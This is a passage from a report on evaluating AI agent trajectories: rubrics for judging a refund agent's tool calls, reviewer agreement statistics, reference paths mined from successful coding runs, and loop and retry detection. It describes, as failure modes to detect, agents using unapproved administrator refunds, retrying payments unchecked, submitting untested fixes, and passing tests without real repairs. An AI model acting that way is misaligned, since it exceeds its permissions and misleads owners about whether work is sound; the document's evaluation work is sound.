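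Labeling a failed run with this vocabulary showed that a coding agent had concluded that its changes worked, observed that it would be prudent to test them, noted that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted them anyway. In 32 more runs, the agent admitted such a limit and then submitted in four of the 16 failures and one of the 16 successes. Those numbers are too small to show that the pattern predicts failure. Reviewers also can't tell from the labels whether the submission was unreasonable, because that depends on whether the owner would rather have an untested fix or none.

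How finely to divide the categories depends on how they will be used. Lu and colleagues automated all three stages of grounded theory and compared the results with expert taxonomies for three benchmarks. Their system recovered 74% to 91% of the experts' failure types and also separated cases that the experts had grouped together. In an online-shopping benchmark, the experts' label "inefficient plan" included agents that kept switching between paging through results and restarting the search, without using anything they had seen. That problem needs a different fix from a plan that is merely too long.

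### A rubric for the refund agent

A rubric turns the categories into decisions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) had domain experts tag the steps of scientific agents with positive, neutral or negative markers, with looping among the negative ones. A similar division suits the refund agent:

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Given what the agent knew, the call obtained information or attempted a change that the task required | find_order after a timeout, to see whether the refund went through |
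| Harmless | The agent could have left the call out, but it changed nothing, cost little and exposed no further personal data | One repeated find_order with the same result |
| Unreasonable | The call risked harm, broke a rule, used broader permissions than necessary or continued a loop | issue_refund again after a timeout, without checking |
| Unclear | The log lacks the evidence, or no other label fits; the reviewer explains why | admin_refund where the log omits approvals |

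Reviewers using the table must judge each call by what the agent could have known before making it and quote the log entry that supports any "unreasonable" label. They label a session unreasonable if it contains at least one unreasonable call.

Every call in run A is necessary. In run B, the second find_order is harmless and the second issue_refund is unreasonable. In run C, the call to admin_refund is unreasonable, assuming nobody approved it. The first issue_refund in runs B and C counts as necessary even though it timed out, because the agent had good reason to make it.

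The "unclear" row follows advice from Dubois and colleagues, who recommend a category for cases that don't fit, since these often reveal gaps in the rubric. They also recommend defining every level and giving examples of what does and doesn't qualify. The "harmless" row keeps small inefficiencies from failing a run. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) argues that minor issues are worth recording because they reveal patterns across many runs, but that they needn't count against a run whose reasoning they didn't affect.

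### Measuring agreement

At least two reviewers then label the same sessions without seeing each other's answers. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in multi-agent systems, annotators first practised on examples with known labels. Three of them then independently reviewed each failed run. They chose the main kind of failure and the earliest step where the trace supported an intervention, and gave evidence for both.

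The obvious measure of success, the percentage of sessions on which reviewers agree, is misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers label 100 sessions, agree on 90, and each mark 10 as unreasonable. The labels must then fall like this:

| | Reviewer 2: unreasonable | Reviewer 2: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: unreasonable | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer 1: reasonable | 5 | 85 |

Two people who each marked 10 sessions at random would agree on most of them anyway. They would both say "unreasonable" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both say "reasonable" with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so their expected agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_e$:

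$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. They agreed on only five of the 15 sessions that at least one of them marked. If Reviewer 2 had called every session reasonable without opening any logs, the two would still have agreed on 90 sessions, but kappa would have been 0.

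Correcting for chance also makes the agreement in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* look weaker. The researchers inspected 50 failures one by one to see whether MAST covered them, and also estimated its coverage from a general mapping between the two taxonomies. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 failures (72%). Because each method found that MAST missed most of them (39 and 33), they would agree on 59% by chance, and kappa is only about 0.32.

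Kappa depends on how often reviewers mark faults. If the two reviewers had each marked 50 sessions and still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80, so a kappa from a set full of faults isn't comparable with one from ordinary traffic. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. For the 100 sessions above, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. Publishing the table of counts alongside kappa lets readers see both problems.

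With that caution, published figures give an idea of how much agreement trained reviewers reach. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the runs. *Repair or Resample?* uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa agreement statistic for more than two reviewers.

| Study | What the reviewers labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Failure modes in 15 traces | 0.88 |
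| Gao and colleagues | Actions in 20 sentences | 0.87 |
| Gao and colleagues | Sub-actions in the same sentences | 0.72 |
| *CodeTracer* | The step where the critical error occurred | 0.73 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | The type of step that failed | 0.81 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | The main kind of failure | 0.62 |

Reviewers seem to agree more readily on what kind of step went wrong than on what was wrong with it. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators chose exactly the same step in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%.

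Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake or faithfully follow a bad rubric. Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement among TRAIL's annotators. Yet *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* found that the annotators sometimes attached related errors to a tool's step and sometimes to the model's, and that some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked. Two of the categories, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", had nearly the same definition. Cemri and colleagues accept a taxonomy only after four model annotators apply it consistently, but they state that this test doesn't show the categories are correct.

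### Settling disputes and revising the rubric

A majority vote is the quickest way to settle a disagreement between reviewers, but it discards the judgment of a lone reviewer who noticed something the others missed. *Repair or Resample?* gave the final decision to a fourth annotator, who read the task, the complete trace and all three sets of labels, and could overrule any label. This uses the evidence well, but the final labels depend heavily on one person.

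Disputes between reviewers are also the best way to find flaws in the rubric. For example, one reviewer might label the last call in run B necessary because it completed the refund, while another might label it unreasonable because the agent hadn't checked whether the first payment went through. Both labels are sensible unless the rubric has a rule that reviewers must ignore how the call turned out.

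Dubois and colleagues made a similar change to their rubric for refusals. It had a category for agents that avoided a task without openly refusing, but it was unclear whether this included agents that gave up and declared the challenge unsolvable. They extended the definition to include these agents, and the revised rubric separated the borderline cases better.

After revising a rubric, reviewers need to test it on new sessions because they have already discussed the old ones. Gao and colleagues used 30 sentences to find and clarify ambiguous definitions, then measured agreement on 20 sentences that neither annotator had seen. They had earlier cut their finest level from 146 categories to 120. Reviewers will need to revise and retest a working agent's rubric in the same way whenever the agent's tools or policies change.

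### What experts know and where they go wrong

Experts can apply unwritten norms. Someone who has worked in a refunds department knows that colleagues would be alarmed if an administrator issued the refund on a small order. They also know the usual consequences of mistakes, including how hard it is to recover a duplicate payment.

Reviewers need preparation to judge whether a path was reasonable. In *CodeTracer*, each annotator received all 15 runs of a given task, the reference solution, and access to the environment to check doubtful cases. Seeing how different agents approached the same problem should help a reviewer recognise an unfamiliar but valid strategy, but the reference solution could make any other route look like a mistake.

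Backtracking is particularly hard to assess, because turning back may be sensible exploration or aimless wandering. *AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model scores for 30 runs by web-browsing agents, using the same written criteria. The correlation was 0.78 for how well the agent divided up its task but only 0.39 for backtracking and exploration. The human annotators were student volunteers, and the comparison can't show whether they or the model judged badly. But criteria that clearly distinguished exploration from wandering would have brought the scores closer together.

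Relying on a single expert hides these difficulties. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* assigned one expert to each scientific environment. This provided specialist knowledge, but no way to tell how much another specialist would have agreed.

Knowing how a run ended can also bias reviewers. If the second issue_refund in run B had paid the customer twice, most reviewers would call it reckless. Because the run ended with a single refund, they may accept it, although the agent had the same information in both cases. Dubois and colleagues advise not telling reviewers what an automatic detector flagged or what result the researchers expect. It makes sense to hide the ending too, by showing the log one step at a time. But some faults show only in their later consequences, so reviewers could label each run first without the ending and then with it, and keep both sets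 of labels.

Reviewing long logs is slow and tiring. A TRAIL annotator took 30 to 40 minutes over each trace, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about 115 minutes. In the coding traces, the checkers changed the label for repeated tool calls most often, so even people looking for needless repetition find it hard to judge by eye.

*MAADBench* (2026) estimates that TRAIL cost about $38 per trace to label, assuming pay of $20 an hour. For Who&When, another set of labelled failures, three experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 traces, or about $9 per trace at the same rate. Specialists usually cost more. At $100 an hour, TRAIL's procedure would cost about $190 per trace. Reviewing 1,000 sessions this way would take more than 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

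*Annotrace* (2026) is a software workbench that converts logs from different systems into one format and lets reviewers attach their own questions to individual steps. A language model can answer these questions first, and reviewers then correct its answers. This saves time but conflicts with the advice to keep reviewers unaware of automatic verdicts, because a tired reviewer may simply accept the suggested label. A team could hide the model's answers in some sessions and compare the two sets of labels to see how much the suggestions influence its reviewers.

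## Can a reasonable path be learned from successful runs?

Written rules and expert review both take a lot of people's time, but many agents have hundreds of recorded successful runs from which a program can infer what a reasonable path looks like. Software engineers had this idea long before language-model agents existed. *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021) traces it to Ammons and colleagues, who in 2002 inferred rules for using software from records of programs running. However, such methods assume that the recorded runs are representative and contain all the correct behaviour, according to *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021).

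### Merging several runs into one tree

A prefix tree acceptor stores several sequences in one tree by merging their shared beginnings. Sahoo and colleagues, whose AgentLens system produced the earlier estimate that one in ten passing runs is lucky, build such a tree for each coding task from runs whose final code passed the tests.

Their program starts by labelling each step with its purpose: exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing), verification (testing or rereading an edited file) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It chooses the label using both the tool's name and what the agent has already edited. Similarly, find_order would count as exploration at the start of a refund and as verification after a payment has timed out. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93). The program's labels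 matched theirs on 94% of the steps where they reached a consensus.

Next, the program decides which steps from different runs count as the same state. Two edits to the same function match, as do two reads of a file whose line ranges overlap by at least 30% and two similarly worded searches made with different search tools. Conversations need a looser test. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the sessions, writes a shared list of activities and uses it to label every turn, so differently worded requests for confirmation get the same label.

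The program then merges the runs, sharing states for as long as the runs agree and branching where they part. Runs A, B and C all ended with one correct refund, so all three qualify as examples. If only tool names count, they produce this tree:

```
start
└─ find_order (A, B, C)
   ├─ check_policy (A, C)
   │  └─ issue_refund (A, C)        A ends here
   │     └─ admin_refund (C)        C ends here
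   └─ find_order (B)
      └─ check_policy (B)
         └─ issue_refund (B)
            └─ issue_refund (B)     B ends here
```

The twelve calls are now eight states, and a new run matches a known success if it follows any path to an ending. But one of those paths ends with administrator powers, and another ends with a second payment attempt that nobody checked. A program that selects its examples by outcome misses the same problems as outcome evaluation.

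### How AgentLens scores a run

Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, using eight models. The 60 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software projects. A task needed at least five passing runs to get a tree, and 47 tasks qualified. That left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. The final set omits 253 passing runs, but the five-run rule explains at most 52 of those omissions, because the 13 excluded tasks had at most four passing runs each.

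AgentLens never scores a run against a tree that contains it. It combines four signals, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Signal | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | 0.20 | Whether the run visits the tree's states in roughly the right order |
| Set coverage | 0.15 | The share of all the tree's states that the run visits, in any order |
| Coherence | 0.30 | Progress from exploration to implementation to verification, with penalties for turning back and for blind retries |
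| Temporal profile | 0.35 | Whether the mix of purposes in the early, middle and late thirds of the run resembles the tree's |

Coherence is the only one of the four that doesn't compare the run with earlier successes. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and before scaling to 100, it is

$$\Phi_{\text{coh}} = \frac{\text{forward moves}}{\text{forward moves} + \text{backward moves}} \times \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right),$$

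where $r$ is the number of blind retries and $n$ the number of transitions between steps. Run A moves forward once, from exploration to implementation, and never turns back, so it scores 1. One of run B's four transitions is a blind retry, which brings it down to 0.75. Run C probably scores 1, since admin_refund is a new action. An agent that responded to the timeout by calling find_order and only then paid again would move forward twice and, if returning from verification to implementation counts as turning back, backward once. It would score 0.67, the lowest of the four, for the most responsible reaction to a timeout.

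Set coverage can also favour the wrong run. If each refund run is scored against a tree built from the other two, run A covers three of eight states, run C three of seven and run B three of four. Run A scores lowest because a short, direct run can't visit many branches. Set coverage has the smallest weight of the signals, but the problem grows with the size of the tree. For example, one agent repaired a fault in the program Pylint in eight steps, and the merged tree for that task had 276 states.

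The quality tiers use a second formula. It gives 25% of the weight to coverage of the single best-matching path, 25% to coherence, 18% to the share of the reference's purposes that the run matched, 12% to similarity in the order of purposes, 10% to structural alignment and 10% to a bonus for passing. A passing run is Ideal at 70 points or more, Solid from 47 to just under 70, and Lucky below 47. Because 65% of the weight is for resemblance to earlier successes and only 25% is for coherence, a run is rated Lucky largely for differing from the reference and only partly for being disorderly.

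### Lucky passes

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky. Sahoo and colleagues sorted the Lucky runs into five kinds with a fixed decision tree:

| Kind of Lucky run | Runs | Mean length in steps | Mean wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix that the agent never checked | 19 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Brute force, with repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 |
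| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 |
| Different but valid approach | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 |

In the most wasteful case, GPT-4.1 had fixed and tested a bug in the web framework Django by step 43, then kept exploring for another 57 steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens to make a one-line change.

It would be natural to assume that Ideal runs waste less than Lucky ones, but the waste signals don't support this. AgentLens looks for five kinds of waste and ignores any pattern that already appears in the reference tree:

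| Kind of waste | Ideal runs affected | Lucky runs affected | Steps wasted per affected Ideal run | Steps wasted per affected Lucky run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 47.6% | 18.0% | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 24.6% | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.6% | 0.8% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cyclic patterns | 41.5% | 15.6% | 3.9 | 3.4 |

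Every kind of waste was more common in Ideal runs than in Lucky ones. Multiplying the shares by the step counts gives about 13 wasted steps in the average Ideal run and 7 in the average Lucky run. This is probably because Ideal runs are longer, as Sahoo and colleagues describe them as long and thorough. An Ideal rating therefore doesn't mean that a run was efficient, which matters to a team that mainly wants to cut costs. Blind retries do help distinguish the tiers, because Lucky runs that had them wasted four times as many steps on them as Ideal runs that did.

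Some Lucky labels may also reflect errors in the data. One task, fixing a bug in the Python library Requests, accounted for 16 of the 122 Lucky runs. GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and scored 88. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 32. It wrote a script to reproduce the bug but, according to Sahoo and colleagues, never edited the source file. They report that GPT-4.1, which scored 22, made no edit either. Since both runs passed, either the tests also accept the unrepaired code or the edits are missing from the logs.

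The score changes every model's rank:

| Model | Pass rate | Mean quality of passing runs | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 66 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 67 | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 57 | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 65% | 56 | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 55 | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
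| GPT-5.3-Codex | 46% | 58 | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 59 | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 63 | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o's rise from last to third place doesn't make it a good choice, because the quality score covers only the one-third of its attempts that worked. Easier tasks don't seem to explain the rise, since the order stays the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 is the more useful warning because it passed often but produced 17 of the 19 quick fixes that nobody checked.

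### Does a high score mean a good process?

Sahoo and colleagues tested whether their combined score separates passing runs from failing ones. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AgentLens reached 0.766. A much simpler method, which compares a run with each earlier success and keeps the best match, reached 0.805.

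Merging the runs into a tree didn't improve prediction, but it helps with diagnosis. For a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the tree splits at the eighth state into two groups of solutions. When an agent edited a third file that belonged to neither group, AgentLens could identify the step where the agent left the known paths. Best-match comparison would have given only a number.

Even a high AUROC would not validate the Lucky label, because the label is meant to identify runs where process and outcome disagree, and a score that predicted outcomes perfectly would identify none. Sahoo and colleagues chose the four weights that best separated passes from failures in 278 pilot runs. They chose the Lucky cutoff in the same way, at 46.4 on the combined score, then rounded it up to 47 and applied it to the other formula. A Lucky run is therefore a successful run whose score resembles a failed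 run's. That is a good reason to review it, but it doesn't prove that the agent behaved unreasonably. The annotators checked the purpose labels but not the tiers. A blind review of Ideal and Lucky runs by people who know the code would supply the missing evidence.

The researchers counted 15 of the Lucky runs (12.3%) as valid but different. Excluding them lowers the overall Lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4%. The true number may be higher, because the program puts a run in this group only after ruling out the other four kinds. The 41 "partial fixes" covered 16.7% of the reference on average, while two runs that Sahoo and colleagues present as valid alternatives covered 11.3% and 14.3%, so low coverage evidently can't distinguish an incomplete repair from an unfamiliar one. About 53% of all passing runs were orderly but had little structural overlap with the tree.

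The results also depend on which runs go into the tree. In a test on one task, the researchers drew ten different sets of four passing runs, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 1 across the sets. When they rebuilt the trees for all 47 tasks from a new random selection that excluded the scored model's own runs, the Lucky rate was 8.3%. Removing Lucky runs from these trees raised the rate to 9.2%. An agent's Lucky rate therefore depends partly on the reference runs, although the broad ranking of models changed little.

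### Keeping only the steps every success shares

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, use successful runs more cautiously. They also merge two to ten passing runs, but keep only the states that appear in every run. In their example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for some text. The main window appears in all three runs, so it is essential, while a loading screen appears in only two, so it is optional.

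The method comes from compilers. One state dominates another if every path from the start to the second state passes through the first. To find the essential states, a program starts at the successful ending and traces back through the states that dominate it. A new run passes if it contains all of these essential states in order and finishes in the right state, whatever else it does in between. This amounts to the in-order match described earlier, except that a program chooses the reference.

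Sharma and colleagues trained the method on three runs and tested it on 25, of which 11 were sound and 14 faulty. It judged all 25 correctly. The agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate, although 82.2% of 25 isn't a whole number, so the figure may come from a different count. The test was small, and a perfect score on 25 runs is compatible with a true accuracy below 90%. It was also fairly easy, because the researchers produced the product fault by leaving out a VS Code extension. The method was much weaker at explaining failures. It correctly attributed eight of the 11 failures caused by product faults, but only one of the three caused by the agent's mistakes.

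For the refund agent, runs A and B would make find_order, check_policy and issue_refund essential steps. An agent that skipped check_policy would fail. Run C would pass, as it does under any in-order match, if the final state is simply "refund recorded".

Learning from three runs can also make a common optional step look required. If valid runs include the step with probability $s$, it appears in all $k$ examples with probability $s^k$. A step that 80% of valid runs take would appear in all three examples about half the time, and the program would then fail every run that left it out.

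### Graphs and automata

A tree keeps every repetition as a separate state, whereas a graph can draw an arrow back to an earlier action, which makes loops visible. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Graphectory, a system that represents each coding run as such a graph. A second type of arrow links directories to the files and blocks of code inside them, so a reviewer can see an agent moving up and down the project's hierarchy. Graphectory also groups actions into three phases: locating the fault (L), patching it (P) and validating the patch (V).

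The sequence of phases summarizes each run. Two agents repaired the same fault in Django with the sequences L₅P₅LPV and L₆P, where the subscripts count consecutive steps in a phase. Their standing instructions asked for LPV. The first agent went back to the code after patching but completed the plan, while the second submitted its patch without running any tests. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) adds summaries of how many runs move from each phase to the next, so developers can compare collections of runs.

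The plan here comes from the agent's instructions, so it is a written reference like those discussed earlier. It works on the first run of a new task and doesn't make past habits the standard, but it assumes that the instructions describe the best way to work.

Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs, covering two coding agents with four models each on 500 tasks. Inefficient patterns were common even in successful runs. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more tasks than the other models but also showed more wasteful patterns while locating faults, apparently because it explored more widely. This result and the waste in AgentLens's Ideal runs both suggest that the number of wasted steps is a poor measure of a run's quality.

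They also used the graph to warn agents during a run. On 86 tasks where an agent had repeatedly gone wrong, warnings shortened the runs and raised the share solved by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. That is roughly 19 tasks solved instead of nine. The comparison favours the warnings, because a task counted as solved without them only if every repeated run solved it, while a single success was enough with them.

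Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, compress runs much further. They build a prefix tree and then merge all states that follow the same kind of action. The result is a finite automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, with one state per kind of action plus a starting state. Across 12 public datasets it had between 7 and 43 states. Rare transitions aside, the automaton for runs A and B would be:

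| After | The agent may |
|---|---|
| Start | find_order |
| find_order | find_order, check_policy |
| check_policy | issue_refund |
| issue_refund | issue_refund, stop |

Merging produced two loops. Run B contained one repeat payment, and the automaton now permits any number of payments. Such overgeneralisation is hard to avoid. A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold implies that no method can be sure of identifying the true process from examples of its behaviour alone. No further example of real behaviour will contradict a model that permits too much. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) adds that merging states is unreliable when the examples are restricted, because the evidence that would distinguish two states may never appear.

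Cho and colleagues build their automaton from both passing and failing runs, and don't claim that it defines good behaviour. How well a run fits the automaton doesn't predict whether the run succeeds (an AUROC of about 0.50). The automaton is still a useful description of runs, but judging them requires outcome labels, which Cho and colleagues use to train a classifier that predicts failure. The classifier uses measures such as how surprising each transition is and how often errors occur in each state. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on simulated telecom support and 0.80 on runs of SWE-agent, another coding agent.

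On SWE-agent, their early-warning rule achieved an F1 of 0.904 after about a third of a run. But 84% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored higher, at 0.914.

One automaton built from the runs of four models also replayed each model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape behaviour more than the model does. But their method almost guarantees that result, because an automaton built this way accepts nearly every run used to build it. Automata built separately for each model provide stronger evidence, since they shared 80% to 92% of their main transitions. If that pattern holds elsewhere, adding runs from more models to a reference may add little variety when the models all use the same tools and instructions.

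### When habits become norms

All methods that learn from past runs risk treating what agents usually do as what they should do. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines one habit that looks like good practice, writing new test files while fixing a bug. On the same 500 tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote such files in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

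Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions given to four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing them as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. Token use or the number of model calls changed substantially for three of the four models.

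A reference learned from successful runs could wrongly require a new test file. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 85% of the runs that solved a task. If that rate were the same for every task, three of its successful runs would all contain a new test file about 61% of the time. A method that keeps the steps shared by all three would then require the file and fail nearly every run by GPT-5.2. None of this shows that checking a repair is pointless, because an agent can run a project's existing tests or try out its change without creating a file.

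Learning from successful runs can just as easily turn bad habits into norms. If most past refund agents called admin_refund after a timeout, a tree built from their runs would contain that branch many times, and an agent that waited for approval would look abnormal. In AgentLens, the possible examples for 30 of the 47 tasks included lucky runs.

New tasks have no past runs, and hard ones may have too few successes. AgentLens could not build a tree for 13 of its 60 tasks. These included any that the agents rarely solved, where a developer would most want guidance. This is less of a problem for repetitive work. For example, all ordinary refunds can share one reference if the program ignores the order number. A change to the refund policy or the tools would still make that reference outdated.

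Some of these problems have practical remedies. A developer can apply strict rules before merging, so that a run with an unapproved admin_refund never becomes an example. People can review successful runs that score badly and add the valid ones to the reference. *Adversarial Specification Mining* describes DICE, a system that also searches for counterexamples. It learns a first set of rules from recorded runs, generates tests designed to break those rules, and learns again from the results. A developer could do something similar for the refund agent by making issue_refund time out on purpose, collecting the different ways agents recover, and asking someone in the refunds department which of them belong in the tree.

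## When does retrying become excessive?

The right response to a timeout depends on what caused it and on what the call does. Retrying makes sense if the next attempt could turn out differently. It becomes excessive when nothing relevant has changed, or when the chance of success no longer justifies the resources and risk involved in another attempt.

### When another attempt can help

An agent can have a good reason to call the same tool again:

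| Reason | Example | When it becomes excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | find_order fails because the connection dropped | The fault persists after several spaced attempts |
| Changed state | find_order after a payment attempt, to see whether it worked | Nothing has happened since the last lookup |
| New arguments | find_order with a corrected order number | The agent guesses at numbers with no reason to expect a match |
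| Polling (checking on a slow process) | find_order every hour until the bank settles the refund | The agent asks far more often than the answer could change |

The error message often shows whether repeating the same call could help. AWS software development kits automatically retry a call after a timeout or when a busy service rejects it. They don't retry after an invalid argument or a failed login, because the same request would fail again.

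Even when the cause is unclear, each failure is evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose 90% of faults are temporary, and a retry has a 50% chance of working if the fault is temporary. The first retry will succeed 45% of the time. After three failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent rises from 10% to 47%, and the next retry has only a 26% chance of working. After five failed retries, that chance falls to 11%. The right limit depends on these probabilities and on the drawbacks of another attempt, so no single number suits every tool.

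### Retry limits and double payments

Software engineers usually cap the number of attempts and lengthen the wait between them. AWS's toolkit for the Kotlin programming language caps attempts at three by default. It uses exponential backoff, which multiplies the wait each time (for example, from one second to two, then four), and jitter, which varies the wait randomly so that many programs don't retry at the same moment. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* explains that retries work well for rare or passing faults but can make things worse when a server is overloaded.

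The same guidance warns against retrying at several layers of a system, because the attempts multiply. If an agent calls find_order three times and the software behind the tool makes three attempts per call, the server receives nine requests. The trajectory shows only the agent's three calls, so a reviewer could badly underestimate the load.

A retry limit should also specify what the agent does after reaching it. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a 16-step genetic analysis and has four layers of recovery, from a quick fix within a step to a separate repair agent. In one test, the researchers removed a file that the analysis needed and left no backup. The system retried the step five times and never called the repair agent.

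Calls that change something need stricter limits. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up an order is idempotent, and so is setting its status to "closed", but paying a refund usually isn't. Run B's retry after a timeout therefore risked a double payment, because the first request might have already gone through or still been in progress.

Checking the order first helps, although a payment still in progress may not show up yet. A safer design gives each refund an idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets the payment system ignore duplicate requests. The agent's software has to reuse the same key for every retry, or the payment system will treat each one as a new refund. With a stable key, the second issue_refund in run B would be a reasonable retry.

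### Rules for detecting loops

Detection rules differ in what they compare and how many repeats they allow. The simplest compare only the tool calls. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of agents by government AI institutes from several countries, which included computer-security challenges. It counted an action as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns.

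OpenRouter, the model-access service, offers a detector that counts repeated tool calls even when the agent uses other tools in between. A repeat counts only if the model had received the previous result, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. Changing the inputs resets the count. Developers choose how many repeats should trigger an action.

Other rules also compare the results of the calls. The coding agent OpenHands has a "stuck detector" that triggers when the same call produces the same result four times or an error three times. It also triggers when two call-and-result pairs alternate for at least six cycles, or when the agent sends three or more messages in a row without meaningful progress.

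Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use a much more sensitive rule. If $a_t$ is the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ its result, the step's signature is

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t),$$

where $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. A step is a looping action if its signature matches that of any earlier step. One repeat is enough, however long ago the first call was, but the two results must be identical to the last character.

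*TIDE* (2026) compares states of the environment instead. A cycle is a sequence of actions that starts and ends in the same state, and a loop is a cycle that immediately repeats the one before it. For example, an agent that opens and closes a door has completed a cycle, and doing so again makes a loop. The Loop Ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{number of actions in repeated cycles}}{\text{total number of actions}}.$$

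*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents LoopRoute, a system that tracks states and actions together. It summarises what the agent can currently observe, such as its location and the objects it holds. If the agent has already taken the same action twice in the same observed state, LoopRoute intercepts the third attempt before it runs.

These rules give different verdicts on the two repeats in run B:

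| Rule | What must recur | Second find_order | Second issue_refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Tool and arguments, three turns in a row | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| OpenRouter | Tool and inputs | Counts as one repeat | Counts as one repeat |
| OpenHands | Call and result, four times | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| DeLoop | Call and result, twice | Flagged | Not flagged |
| *TIDE* | A cycle, twice in a row | Flagged | Not flagged |
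| LoopRoute | Observed state and action, three times | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Run B's Loop Ratio is 0.2 because one of its five actions repeats a cycle. If the agent had called check_policy between the two lookups, the ratio would be 0 because the second lookup would no longer directly follow the first, but DeLoop would still flag the repeat.

DeLoop doesn't flag the second issue_refund because the first call returned a timeout and the second returned a success, yet this is by far the riskier of the two repeats. Loop rules detect wasted effort rather than danger, so the earlier rule about checking the order after a timeout is still necessary.

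### How often agents loop

Seah and colleagues found repetitive actions in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. They also measured stagnant reasoning, which they defined as a Jaccard similarity of more than 75% between the agent's reasoning at consecutive steps. Jaccard similarity is usually calculated as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. The models differed much more in stagnant reasoning, which appeared in 3.6% and 55.3% of their runs. The model with less stagnant reasoning tended to give up, while the other kept restating its plan.

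The more repetitive model also reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of challenges. Doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. A limit on tokens or calls can therefore save a lot of computation with little loss in success rate, even if no detector detects the loop.

Chen and colleagues tested agents on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent must solve through many tool calls. They measured the loop rate, the share of tasks with at least one looping action. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a loop rate of 29.0% when it could see its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the agent had to replace older messages with a summary at 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

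Part of the explanation is that agents lose the record of what they have done. The researchers took 300 points from these runs and sampled the agent's next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

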